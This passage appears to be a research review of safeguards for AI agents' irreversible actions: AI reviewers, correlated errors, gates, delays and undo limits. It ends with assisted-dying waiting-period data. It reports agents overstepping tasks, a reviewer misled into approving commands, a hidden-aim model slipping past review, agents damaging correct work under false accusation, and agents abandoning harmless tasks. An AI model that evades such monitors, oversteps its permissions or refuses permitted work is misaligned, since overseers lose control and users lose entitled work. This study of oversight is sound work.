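| Material given to the reviewer | Dangerous tasks that ended in damage | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with the model's own prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with a report of the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

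Without the report, the model treated as suspicious any command whose effects it could not see. Extra facts similarly helped the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study. But the report describes only one trial run with no network connection, and a program that can detect the trial could behave well until the trial ends.

### OpenAI's and Microsoft's reviewers

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain folders but cannot reach the internet. It needs approval only for actions outside the sandbox, and a separate AI agent can approve or refuse them in the user's place. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, illustrates the proportions with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex took 9,280 of these inside the sandbox, and the other 720 went to the reviewer,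 which refused seven. Codex found a safer way in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's explanations | Hidden from the reviewer | Visible, except private reasoning |
| Tool results | Hidden from the reviewer | Visible |
| Overreach missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |
| Proper actions blocked | 0.4% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |

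OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide for users, adds that the reviewer can look up missing facts, though it rarely does. This means it can check where the agent found the name of a job the agent plans to cancel, which Claude Code's reviewer cannot do. But it may also see persuasive excuses and planted text. Anthropic's comparison favoured hiding this material, though that was one company's test of its own reviewer.

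The rates in the table don't show which reviewer is better, because OpenAI tested its reviewer on artificial cases of overreach and Anthropic used real ones. OpenAI's false-block figure is also accurate only if users were right to approve the requests its reviewer refused. Given how readily Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, some of those refusals may have been correct.

Both reviewers missed more overreach than attacks. OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of overreaching actions and 0.7% of attacks through planted instructions, although the latter figure rises to 9.8% if less serious kinds of damage are included. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of overreach and 5.7% of data leaks. One likely reason is that sending passwords to a stranger's server is wrong in almost any conversation, while a deletion may be what the user wanted.

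Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewer never examines what the agent does inside the sandbox, and that testers misled it into approving some commands. They also warn that a model concealing its aims could submit a request that looks harmless.

In Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype, the AI judge decides only whether to ask the user for permission. A false alarm adds one permission prompt instead of sending the agent on a detour, but the user makes the final decision and may approve the action without reading the request.

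In Codex, a user can approve one retry of a refused action. The reviewer then examines the action again, taking that approval into account, and may still refuse it. This is safer than an appeal in which the user's decision is final.

### How often two models fail together

OpenAI and Anthropic both use their own models to review their own agents, so an agent and its reviewer may well misread the same request. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and somewhat more often if they come from the same company.

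When more accurate models were wrong, they also agreed with each other more often. A more accurate reviewer may therefore be more likely to share the mistakes that a good agent still makes. Using a reviewer from another company does not guarantee independence. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection between them.

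*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) measured how such agreement affects a group of models. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. All fifteen were wrong on 1.6% of questions. Fifteen models with independent errors would all fail on only about one question in 33,000, even if each model failed half the questions.

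Shared errors do less damage when any one reviewer can stop an action. At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and a veto needs only one reviewer to object, while a majority vote needs eight. However, false blocks accumulate under a veto, according to the chain formula. Because legal questions differ from permission decisions, the contrast between votes and vetoes applies to both, but the percentages do not.

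AI models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. Other research puts the usual range for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the models' correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event leads all forecasters to make errors.

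A test question may have a wrong answer that any model is likely to choose. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares the errors each pair of models shares with how often other models choose the same wrong answers. Choosing a reviewer carefully can reduce only the overlap specific to the pair. An instruction such as "Clean up old branches" may mislead a reviewer from any company in the same way.

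### Asking the agent to check itself

The simplest arrangement is to ask the agent itself whether it should go ahead, without a second model. In *SEAM* (November 2026), Zhou, Xiong and colleagues tested this on agents that operate a computer through its screen. They built 600 office tasks that each became harmful only when the agent combined facts from different pages.

In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page lists the session as a hot tub at 40 °C, and another records that she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Each task has a matching harmless version, which here offers a pool at 32 °C. Scores are based on the booking site's log of what the agent confirmed, so they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the agent's conduct.

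General-purpose models from Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, took the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, nearly always after opening the page with the decisive fact. Zhou and colleagues then showed several of these models the same pages and asked whether to proceed. Models that reasoned before answering chose "stop" for 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks, but they had carried out 18% to 51% of those tasks when acting as agents. They answered "stop" in more than four fifths of the cases where they had done harm.

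The timing of the question might matter, so Zhou and colleagues also interrupted one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on the last page before confirmation. They continued each run from that point twice, once without comment and once after asking whether to carry out the action.

| | Harmful confirmations without the question | With the question |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, model not reasoning | 92% | 86% |
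| All tasks, model reasoning | 76% | 64% |
| Reasoning, warning on the current page | 64% | 37% |
| Reasoning, warning in an earlier email | 81–82% | 77–78% |

The question helped mainly when the agent could see the warning. Asking it reduced the amount of harmless work completed by less than three percentage points. Asking again achieves little unless it reminds the agent of the relevant fact, as with people who are asked "Are you sure?" a second time.

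The same model did far better as a separate reviewer. Zhou and colleagues gave it a short set of the relevant pages and told it to look for risks to anyone involved. With reasoning, it approved 0.2% of the harmful actions, compared with the 39% it had carried out as an agent. It also withheld approval from 10% of the harmless actions. Without reasoning, that figure rose to two thirds, which would be too high for practical use.

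The same model produced both the 0.2% and the 39%, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the gap. The reviewer had a narrower task and saw the facts side by side. Trębacz and colleagues give another reason to separate the roles: developers optimise the main agent to complete tasks, so it may treat an approval step as an obstacle. In the spa example, however, the researchers had picked out the relevant pages. A reviewer built like Claude Code's, which receives no tool results, would not have seen the note about Mei's pregnancy.

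Models from Anthropic and OpenAI carried out at most 3.6% of the harmful tasks, so some agents can check themselves. But several left much of the harmless work undone. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, took no harmful action but stopped without finishing 21% of the tasks' harmless counterparts. Zhou and colleagues ran most tasks only once per model and tested the last-minute question on a single model, so its effect on other models is unknown.

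Agents are also unreliable at repairing their own mistakes. Wu and colleagues tested a system that shows the agent what each command changed and leaves it to reverse anything wrong. The agent reversed changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, but 35.3% of the tasks still ended in damage. When an outside reviewer judged the observed effects before the changes became final, 6.9% did.

### Evidence or a second confirmation

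A program outside the agent can require more than a yes before an action goes ahead. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested such a gate in September 2026 on agents falsely accused of mistakes in work they had done correctly. In one of the 365 tasks, a manager blames a website's approved security certificate for a fault. One agent established that there was no replacement and that removing the certificate would cut off secure access to the site, but removed it anyway.

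In every task, the facts that would have refuted the accusation were in a system the agent could not access. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. Across 14 models in Claude Code, agents damaged correct work in 12.5% to 60.1% of runs.

Mao and colleagues then tried three safeguards on two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, each in four different agent programs.

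| Safeguard | Runs with damage to correct work |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9% |
| Written rule that the agent must present new evidence before reversing verified work | 13.2% |
| Gate that withholds destructive actions until the agent cites evidence or the user confirms again | 11.9% |
| The same gate, active only when the agent shows signs of giving in to the accusation | 10.8% |

The gate reduced the share of damaging runs by 72%, and the written rule, which nothing enforced, reduced it by 69%. Most of the benefit may therefore come from telling the agent what counts as a reason to act. However, a gate still applies when the agent ignores its instructions. The selective version did slightly better, but it responds to the same behaviour that the benchmark scores, so it may do less well against other kinds of error.

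All the accusations in the test were false, so a gate that refused every change would have scored perfectly. The experiment does not measure how often the gate would block justified repairs, and Mao and colleagues leave true accusations to future work. Either evidence or a second confirmation was enough to pass the gate, so the 72% does not show how much the confirmation contributes. In an office, the person asked to confirm may be the manager who made the false accusation, who is likely to confirm it.

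## Tests of delayed execution and undo in software

A gate that asks for a second confirmation works only if somebody gives the right answer at that moment. A delayed action needs no answer and goes ahead at the end of the period unless somebody objects. Waiting will not change the agent's decision, so a delay helps only if people notice or learn something while the old state can still be recovered.

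### A month before a key disappears

Cloud providers delay the deletion of encryption keys. Deleting a key makes everything encrypted under it permanently unreadable, so one command can destroy years of data. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, requires a waiting period of 7 to 30 days before it deletes a key. The customer can choose the length (the default is 30 days) and can cancel the deletion until the period ends.

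AWS keeps no record of what customers have encrypted under a key, so nobody can look up what deleting the key would destroy. The waiting period partly makes up for this. The key stops working as soon as the customer schedules the deletion, so a program that still needs it fails, and an alarm can report the attempt while the customer can still cancel the deletion. If the key kept working until the last day, the wait would not reveal which programs needed it. Hiding branches for a week before erasing them follows the same design, which programmers call soft deletion.

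A delay before destruction reveals only the problems that occur during it. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* gives the example of a key that a process uses once a quarter. If the owner schedules the key's destruction at a random point in the quarter, a 30-day wait has about a one in three chance of including the next use, and a 7-day wait about one in thirteen. Google Cloud advises owners to keep such a key disabled until the quarterly process has run, and only then schedule its destruction. The wait can last up to 120 days, according to Google Cloud's *Key version states*, but the owner must set its length when creating the key.

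AWS's alarm also misses some uses of a key. Some keys come in pairs, with a public half that anyone can download and use to encrypt messages. People outside AWS can keep using the public half during and after the wait without triggering the alarm or getting any warning. Once the private half is gone, nobody can read their messages.

Whoever requests a deletion should not be able to choose the shortest wait, particularly if the request comes from an agent. AWS's *Schedule key deletion* explains how administrators can enforce a minimum wait. Google Cloud can notify on-call staff that a secret, such as a stored password, is scheduled for destruction, so that they can restore it in time. All this documentation explains how the delays work but gives no figures on how many mistaken deletions customers have cancelled.

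### New packages and the time it takes to find malware

Better figures exist for software packages, the ready-made components programmers use to build their programs. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can publish a malicious new version, and automatic tools may install it within minutes. If it steals passwords, the theft cannot be undone. A hold on new versions, usually called a cooldown, makes the tools ignore each version until it has been public for some days.

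GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a September 2025 attack on chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. The malicious versions were available for roughly two hours. GitHub also cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, in which a hold on new versions could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious ones. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days by default before proposing a new version. Willison (2026), in *Quoting GitHub Changelog*, dates the change to July 2026.

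Extending a hold from one week to two seems to stop few additional attacks. William Woodruff, who argued for such holds in November 2025, examined ten attacks. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that eight of them had a window of less than a week. Fourteen days would have stopped nine, according to the passage from Woodruff quoted in *on dependency cooldowns* (2025). The second week would therefore have stopped one more of the ten attacks, while delaying every harmless release by another week. Ten cases are a small sample, and even if they were chosen at random, the true share of attacks that a one-week hold would stop could lie between about 44% and 97%.

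The attacks studied were not a random sample, because they could not include undiscovered ones. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole AWS credentials and stayed on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, from March 2021 until its discovery in November 2024, longer than any practical hold. Programmers had downloaded it 37,100 times by then. Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* points out that holds also don't help against honest mistakes that leave a program insecure, since these can go unnoticed for years.

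A more basic objection is that the figures were collected while most people weren't waiting to install new releases. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that the method relies on less careful users to install the malware first and get hurt. If everyone waited a week, discovery might come a week later. Automatic scanners weaken this objection because they can find malware without anyone installing it first. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a scanner that examined 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days and found an average of 2.48 malicious ones a day, with two false alarms a day for a person to dismiss. A scanner may still miss an attack designed to evade it, and how much of today's quick discovery depends on early victims is unknown.

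Delaying some updates is also riskier than delaying others. A new version may fix a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, so every day of delay is dangerous. Dependabot exempts security updates from the hold for this reason.

Holds also fail for mundane reasons. Dependabot's hold does not affect a person who types an installation command by hand. For one kind of component, it counts from the date the author prepared the version, so a version prepared 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day hold. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found a project that had no delay because it had misspelled the setting. Of the 1,462 popular projects they studied, only 135 turned the hold on in its first ten months, when it was optional. Most of these chose a flat seven days, and few set different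 delays for large and small updates. Later making the hold a default has probably increased coverage more than any fine-tuning could.

Agents make the gaps more important because they install packages without being asked. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes a coding agent that decided to update a project's list of package versions while a popular package, LiteLLM, was compromised. The update downloaded and ran the malware, which was noticed only because the computer was under unusual load. The hold has to be in the package manager, the program that installs packages regardless of who requests them, because a hold in a separate update tool would not have applied to that agent.

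### Waiting for a fact instead of a date

*Cordon* (2026) describes a trade-off that affects every check on an agent. A later check can be based on more of the agent's actions but may come too late to prevent harm. Holding back only the final, irreversible step eases this conflict, since the agent can finish everything else first.

Such a hold can end when a particular fact is settled rather than at a set time. In *MemTX* (2026), an agent that wants to pay a refund must wait until the system confirms or rejects its belief that the customer is entitled to one. *CoAgent* (2026) deals with several agents working on the same system at once. It blocks payments and emails to outsiders until every agent ahead in the queue has finalized its changes, because one of those changes might remove the reason for the payment. Neither rule prolongs the wait once the answer is known, but both require somebody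 to work out beforehand which fact matters. A fixed delay allows time for an unforeseen problem to come to light.

### Five levels of reversibility

All these designs need a way to tell which actions to hold. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme sorts an agent's actions into five levels by what it would take to recover from them.

| Level | What recovery takes | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Act |
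| R1, restorable | Writing back a full record, without outside help and before any outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, to an acceptable state | Ask, or draw on a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

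If an action has several effects, the worst one sets the level. A tool that the scheme doesn't recognise counts as R4.

Waghmare and Sufi tested the scheme on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, in simulated office and customer-service tasks. Some runs contained planted instructions, and in 29 of these they could identify the action that made the attack succeed. Their guard would have referred all 29 actions to a person. A simple rule that refers every action that changes something would have referred 18 of them.

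The other 11 were web retrievals, which can leak data because a web address can carry stolen text to an attacker's server. The guard therefore treats a retrieval as a possible leak once the agent has read any data in the same session, unless the destination is on an approved list. When Waghmare and Sufi counted retrievals as ordinary reading, the result fell back to 18. The advantage therefore came entirely from this rule about leaks, not from the five levels themselves.

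Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard produced 1,904 prompts and the simple rule produced 1,895. The totals are close mainly because most of the runs were customer-service tasks, in which both rules produced prompts equally often. In the 21 harmless runs that used a workplace chat system, the guard produced 47 prompts and the simple rule 34. In other office tasks, the guard produced four fewer prompts than the simple rule. For an agent that reads messages and browses the web, the guard may therefore produce over a third more prompts than the simple rule.

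Both rules also prompt the user often. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent completed its task, 651 would have included at least one prompt under the guard. A prompt stops an action only if the person refuses it. If people refused as rarely as Anthropic's paid testers did, they would stop about four of the 29 harmful actions. The replay could not measure how many actions people would stop, because nobody answered any prompts and the recorded agents never had to react to a refusal.

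The ratings are drafts. Waghmare and Sufi prepared a list of 536 tools with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI model had proposed. Only 75 of the reviewed ratings matched the list, and nearly all the others were stricter. Sufi confirmed 30 of the 34 tools that the list called irreversible, but only one of the 31 that it called restorable. Disagreement matters most for the restorable tools, rated R1, because an agent may use them to make changes without asking.

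### An undo that destroys someone else's work

People overrate reversibility partly because they picture the undo happening immediately. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a small text file, sometimes had a colleague edit it afterwards, and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's change.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Merge the versions |
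|---|---|---|---|
| No further edits | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| Colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | No undo, work kept | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| Colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work lost | No undo, work kept | No undo, work kept |

Each result was the same for all four versions of the file. A test that only compared the restored file with the original would have counted the first column as a complete success. Similarly, in a database, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had since added. In Git, a command meant to undo the agent's latest change instead removed a colleague's later change from the project's history and left the agent's in place.

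Recovery also depends on details that an agent is unlikely to know. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved text in a more elaborate editor.

These were tiny artificial files and databases, chosen to probe particular weaknesses, and the edits never happened at the same moment. The experiments prove that such losses can occur but don't measure how often. They also give a reason to prefer delaying an action to undoing it later. Nobody builds on the result of an action while it is on hold, but once it has taken effect, later work accumulates that an undo may destroy.

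### Approvals that lapse

Long delays can make approvals outdated. If a user approves a deletion on Monday and it happens the following Monday, the reasons for approving it may no longer hold. Even within minutes, an agent can change a file after a person has reviewed it.

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose tying each approval to exactly what the reviewer saw. In their main example, a coding agent requests to merge new code into a protected project. The system stores the reviewer's decision in a log that nobody can rewrite, together with the evidence, the version of the rules in force and a digital fingerprint of the code. A separate program, the only one that holds the credential for merging, compares the request with this record. If the agent has altered even one line since the approval, the fingerprint no longer matches and the request goes back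 for review. An old approval can cover a new request only if the code, the rules and the test results are unchanged.

The separate credential is essential. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding agents such as Claude Code usually run commands with access to the user's credentials, so an agent could perform the merge directly and skip the check.

Tests of parts of the design used 271,035 records of past human decisions, partly to measure how often old approvals could replace new ones. In code review, the context matched an earlier case so rarely that reusing approvals would have avoided only 0.9% of reviews. For suggestions to writers, it would have avoided 72%, but in about 38% of those cases the person had decided differently from before. A rule that let short, apparently low-risk translations skip review did worse, since people had made a different decision in roughly 63% of the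 cases it added. The records don't show which decisions were right, and the merging program never ran in a live system. The results are still a reason for caution about the option to approve similar commands permanently, because that option defines "similar" much more loosely than these tests did.

A fingerprint can show that a request has changed, but not that the circumstances around it have. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to put a dataset into use because it has passed validation. A routine audit note and a failed validation both give the data a new version number. A check that requires the same version number blocks the action in both cases, although only the failed validation makes it unsafe. A check that the data are still valid blocks it only after the failed validation, so it has a lower false-block rate, but its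 miss rate is probably higher because it will miss any danger its author forgot to include. A system that holds a deletion for a long time should run either check at both the start and the end of the wait.

### Finding the way back before acting

Another approach is to require a way to reverse an action before the agent takes it. *POLAR* describes a system that searches for a sequence of steps that would undo the proposed action. Its designers list by hand which tools undo which others and score each undo from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores close to 1, a compensating step such as a cancellation with a fee scores less, and an effect on outsiders scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the system blocks the action if that score is below 0.80.

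The designers tested the system with six AI models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Scores for completing tasks correctly rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. For the airline, four of the weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. For the shop, five of the six models did worse, and one fell from 0.46 to 0.21. Because the system checked whether an action was reversible rather than whether the user had authorised it, it often blocked returns and exchanges, which are hard to reverse but which many customers want.

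The search may have contributed little even to the airline result. In a separate test, the designers removed nearly all the airline's inverse actions from the list, so the system blocked almost every change. The score rose by 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Weak agents may have scored higher simply because they made fewer changes. The scores also don't measure prevented harm, so the experiment doesn't show whether the search is any safer than blocking every change.

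*CoAgent* avoids some of the guesswork by preparing the undo itself. Before an agent deletes a database, the tool saves a copy of its structure and contents, because no later command could rebuild the database without one. Waghmare and Sufi also withhold the edit if the copy fails. Saving copies did little to reduce interruptions in their recorded runs, removing one prompt from the 1,209 harmless runs, because few of the actions were private file changes that a copy could fully restore.

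### What no undo reaches

Zhai and colleagues point out that a program can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point but can restore the outside world only in part. Resetting one without the other is risky, since an agent that has lost the record of a payment may pay again.

*UndoBench* (2026) tested two models in cases where a change succeeded but the confirmation never reached the agent. Each model recovered properly in only about 21% or 22% of cases. Giving each request a unique label, so that the server carries out a repeated request only once, raised this to about 33%. The estimates are rough, with an interval from 3% to 44% for one model without the labels, but they give little support to the idea that agents can be left to recover from failures on their own.

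Sent messages and settled payments leave nothing to restore. A refund needs the recipient's cooperation. Waghmare and Sufi place every intended disclosure to outsiders at R4, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. They class physical changes as at least R3, since someone may have to repair the result in person. Delay helps with such effects only if it comes before the act. Email programs that offer to "undo" a sent message hold it for a few seconds before sending it.

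This kind of hold protects only against actions that someone has recognised as irreversible. In the 11 recorded attacks that the simple rule missed, the leak was a request to read a web page, which a system that delayed only messages and payments would have allowed immediately.

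## What happened when laws changed waiting periods

Governments that allow assisted dying count the requests, withdrawals and deaths, whereas cloud providers publish no count of the deletions that customers cancel during a wait. Some of these governments have also shortened the waiting period, which creates a natural experiment. Patients were not randomly assigned to a long or short wait, but comparing the years before and after the change may still show what effect the wait had.

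California made the sharpest change. A terminally ill adult there who wants assisted dying must make two spoken requests to a doctor, and in January 2022 the state cut the minimum time between them from 15 days to 48 hours.

### Who died during the fifteen days

The campaign for the change relied heavily on one study. Huong Nguyen and colleagues at Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a health system with more than four million members, followed patients who asked about assisted dying in the law's first year. *Kaiser Permanente Southern California Study Shows California End of Life Option Act* (Lynch, 2018) reports that 379 people inquired and 176 of them made a first request. Of those 176, 92 received a prescription and 84 did not. At least 68 of the 92 used the prescription, eight did not, and the outcome for the other 16 was unknown.

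Advocates have quoted the study in conflicting ways. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 380* (2021), an analysis for California's lawmakers, records the sponsor's claim that a third of eligible patients died before the waiting period ended. The sponsor was the political arm of Compassion & Choices, which campaigns for access to assisted dying. The group's own press release, *Participation in California End of Life Option Act Dips Slightly*, reports that a third died before completing the whole process and only 21% died during the 15-day waiting period.

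The 21% figure is ambiguous. If it is a share of everyone who inquired, 80 people died during the wait, and if it is a share of those who made a first request, 37 did. Deaths during the wait therefore amounted to between 21% and 45% of the people who began it. The "third" is ambiguous in the same way. If it means a third of the 379 people who inquired, then 126 died, but only 84 began the wait without getting a prescription, so at least 42 died before the 15 days started.

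Subtracting the deaths leaves between 4 and 47 people who began the process and stopped for another reason, such as a change of mind or a doctor's finding that they did not qualify. These are the people a waiting period is supposed to help, but the counts do not separate the reasons they stopped.

The press release also estimated that the law's barriers had denied 943 Californians a prescription. KFF Health News' *New California Law Eases Aid-in-Dying Process* reports that 2,858 people had received prescriptions by the end of 2020, and 943 is 33% of that number. Everyone in that group had completed the process, so it is the wrong base for estimating how many people could not complete it.

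### The rise in prescriptions

Prescriptions rose by 47% in the first year of the shorter wait, from 863 to 1,270, Haring reported for the advocacy group Death with Dignity. The state first reported 772 prescriptions for 2021 and later raised that figure. Measured from the first count, the rise was 65%.

Oregon, which did not change its waiting period that year, is a rough comparison. Its prescriptions rose about 13%, from 383 to 431. General growth in demand is therefore unlikely to explain most of California's increase, although one comparison state is weak evidence.

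The increase is about as large as would be expected from the Kaiser figures. If the 37 to 80 people who died during the wait had all lived long enough to get a prescription, the number of prescriptions would have been 40% to 87% higher. Both percentages are upper limits, since some of these people would have died during even a short process or failed to qualify. The match is consistent with the advocates' account, but some of the additional recipients may have been people who would have changed their minds during a longer wait.

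Prescriptions barely rose in 2023, to 1,281, but reached 1,591 in 2024 and 1,839 in 2025. The 48-hour rule stayed the same throughout, so the later growth needs another explanation.

California also changed more than the waiting period. The Senate analysis lists the removal of a final form on which patients confirmed their decision within the 48 hours before taking the drug. Under the new rules, a request made to one doctor still counts when the patient moves to another. According to Kaiser Permanente's *California End of Life Option Act*, the waiting period now starts with the first request to any physician, even one who does not take part or cannot complete the examination that day. Each of these changes alone could have raised the number of prescriptions.

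### Do more people leave the prescription unused?

If the shorter wait let more people get the prescription on a passing wish, more recipients should later change their minds, and the share who never use it should rise.

Of the 1,839 recipients in 2025, 63.0% died after taking the prescribed drugs and 16.3% died of their illness or another cause, according to the California Department of Public Health's *California End of Life Option Act 2025 Data Report* (2026). The table also gives the corresponding figures from the department's *California End of Life Option Act 2023 Data Report* (2024), its *California End of Life Option Act 2024 Data Report* (2025) and its report on 2017, the first full year of the law.

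| Year and minimum wait | Recipients | Used the prescription | Died without using it | Not known | Unused, among known outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, 15 days | 577 | 62.9% | 14.9% | 22.2% | 19.2% |
| 2023, 48 hours | 1,281 | 65.2% | 13.3% | 21.5% | 16.9% |
| 2024, 48 hours | 1,591 | 61.7% | 13.9% | 24.4% | 18.4% |
| 2025, 48 hours | 1,839 | 63.0% | 16.3% | 20.7% | 20.6% |

The share of people who left the prescription unused did not rise. Among those whose outcome is known, it was 19.2% in 2017 and 18.8% in the three later years combined. The cumulative share of recipients who had used the prescription also changed little, from just under two thirds at the end of 2020 to 66.2% at the end of 2025.

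The test could easily miss a moderate effect. If a tenth of the 407 additional recipients in 2022, or 41 people, had a passing wish and never used the prescription, the unused share would rise by about three percentage points. The share changed by that much between 2023 and 2025 without any change in the wait.

Missing outcomes could hide a larger effect. Doctors' follow-up forms often arrive late, so the first count for each year is too low. The department first reported 1,032 deaths under the law in 2024, but its tables listed 1,113 a year later. If all 81 extra deaths were among that year's recipients, the share who used the prescription would be about 67% instead of 61.7%. Follow-up time also complicates comparisons between studies. CancerNetwork's *Terminal Cancer Patients in California Made Majority of Aid-In-Dying Drug Requests* notes that Nguyen and colleagues suggested it as a reason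 use was higher in their study than in one from Oregon.

Other changes may have pushed the share in opposite directions. The shorter wait lets people closer to death qualify, and some of them will die before using the prescription without having changed their minds. Dropping the final form probably had the reverse effect, because some patients had been too weak or disoriented to sign it. Later recipients may also have had different illnesses from earlier ones, or been more or less likely to want the prescription only as reassurance.

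The test's most serious weakness is that it cannot distinguish people who used the prescription during a passing wish from those whose wish was settled. It detects only people whose wish passes after they receive the prescription and before they use it. The steady share is therefore evidence that no large group of recipients quickly reconsidered, but it provides little evidence about how often people acted on a passing wish, which is the error a waiting period most needs to prevent.

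### Oregon's exemption for people close to death

Oregon also generally requires 15 days between two spoken requests, but since 2020 it has exempted patients whom doctors expect to live fewer than 15 days after the first request. The Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026) records exemptions for 193 of 637 recipients in 2025, or 30%.

This rule addresses the most serious problem in the Kaiser figures, death during the wait, but most patients still have to wait. In California, by contrast, 82.5% of those who began the process and received a prescription in 2025 waited less than 15 days. The other 17.5% waited longer than the law required. Some may have wanted more time, and others may have waited for appointments, since the two requests are only part of the process.

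The median time from first request to death in Oregon was 24 days in 2025, compared with 39 days for deaths from 1998 to 2023. The exemption probably explains part of the fall, but patients are also coming to their prescribing doctor later. The median patient had known that doctor for four weeks in 2025, compared with nine weeks in the earlier period.

This kind of exemption relies on doctors' forecasts of death, which are imprecise. Of the 400 people who died under the Oregon law in 2025, 24 had outlived the six-month prognosis that made them eligible. The summary does not include the number of exempted patients who would have lived longer than 15 days. Philomath News' *Oregon bill would reduce administrative burden for patients seeking physician assisted death* describes a proposal to cut the general wait to seven days. The result would then depend less on such forecasts, but people with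 months to live would also have a shorter wait.

### Canada removed one wait and added another

Canada went further in March 2021 and abolished the ten-day reflection period for people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable. The same law extended assisted dying to people whose death was not reasonably foreseeable, but required at least 90 days of assessment for them. Doctors or nurse practitioners can shorten the 90 days if the person is about to lose the capacity to decide.

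During the 90 days, the two assessors must consult someone with expertise in the condition that causes the suffering, unless one of them has that expertise. They must also tell the person about other ways to relieve the suffering, such as counselling, disability support and palliative care, and offer consultations with the services that provide them. The government had removed the ten-day period partly because practitioners reported that most patients had thought the matter through before they signed a request.

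Health Canada, the federal health department, reports how many requests people withdrew and how many people died of other causes first.

| Year | Requests | Withdrawn | Died first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7,336 | 3.6% | 15.2% |
| 2020 | 9,375 | 2.5% | 12.7% |
| 2021, reflection period ends in March | 12,286 | 1.9% | 13.2% |
| 2022 | 16,104 | 1.9% | 13.3% |
| 2023 | 19,660 | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| 2024 | 22,535 | 3.1% | 17.8% |

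Withdrawals had already fallen before the change, and they rose again from 2023. Health Canada broadened its reporting that year to include requests not made in writing, so later figures are not strictly comparable with earlier ones. A lower withdrawal rate would not necessarily mean that fewer people had doubts, because people with less time to withdraw may be less likely to do so.

The share of patients who died before receiving an assisted death did not fall either, although preventing such deaths was one of the main arguments for shortening the wait. This may be because the old Canadian law already let practitioners shorten the ten days for a patient who was about to die or lose capacity, much as Oregon's exemption does. Where such an exception works, abolishing the general wait should prevent few additional deaths during it, and would mainly benefit people who would have survived the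 ten days but suffered through them.

### The case for waiting

A wish to die can change quickly, even in people whose illness will not improve. Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999), in *Will to live in the terminally ill*, repeatedly asked 168 cancer patients in palliative care to rate their will to live on a 100-point scale. The patients' largest changes averaged 33 points over 12 hours and 68 points over 30 days. Depression, anxiety and breathlessness were among the strongest predictors of will to live, and treatment can often relieve all three. A doctor who hears one request for assisted death, or two requests two days apart, may be seeing the patient only when their will to live is lowest.

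Waiting can also expose pressure from others. Someone who has talked a patient into a request has to keep up that influence until the second request, and relatives, nurses and the doctor have more chances to notice it. California requires the doctor to ask about coercion in private, but a frightened patient may not speak freely in one conversation. Pressure can also be unintended. Doctors reported that 40% of the people who died under Oregon's law in 2025 had been concerned about being a burden. That worry can be part of a considered decision, or it can ease when the family gets help.

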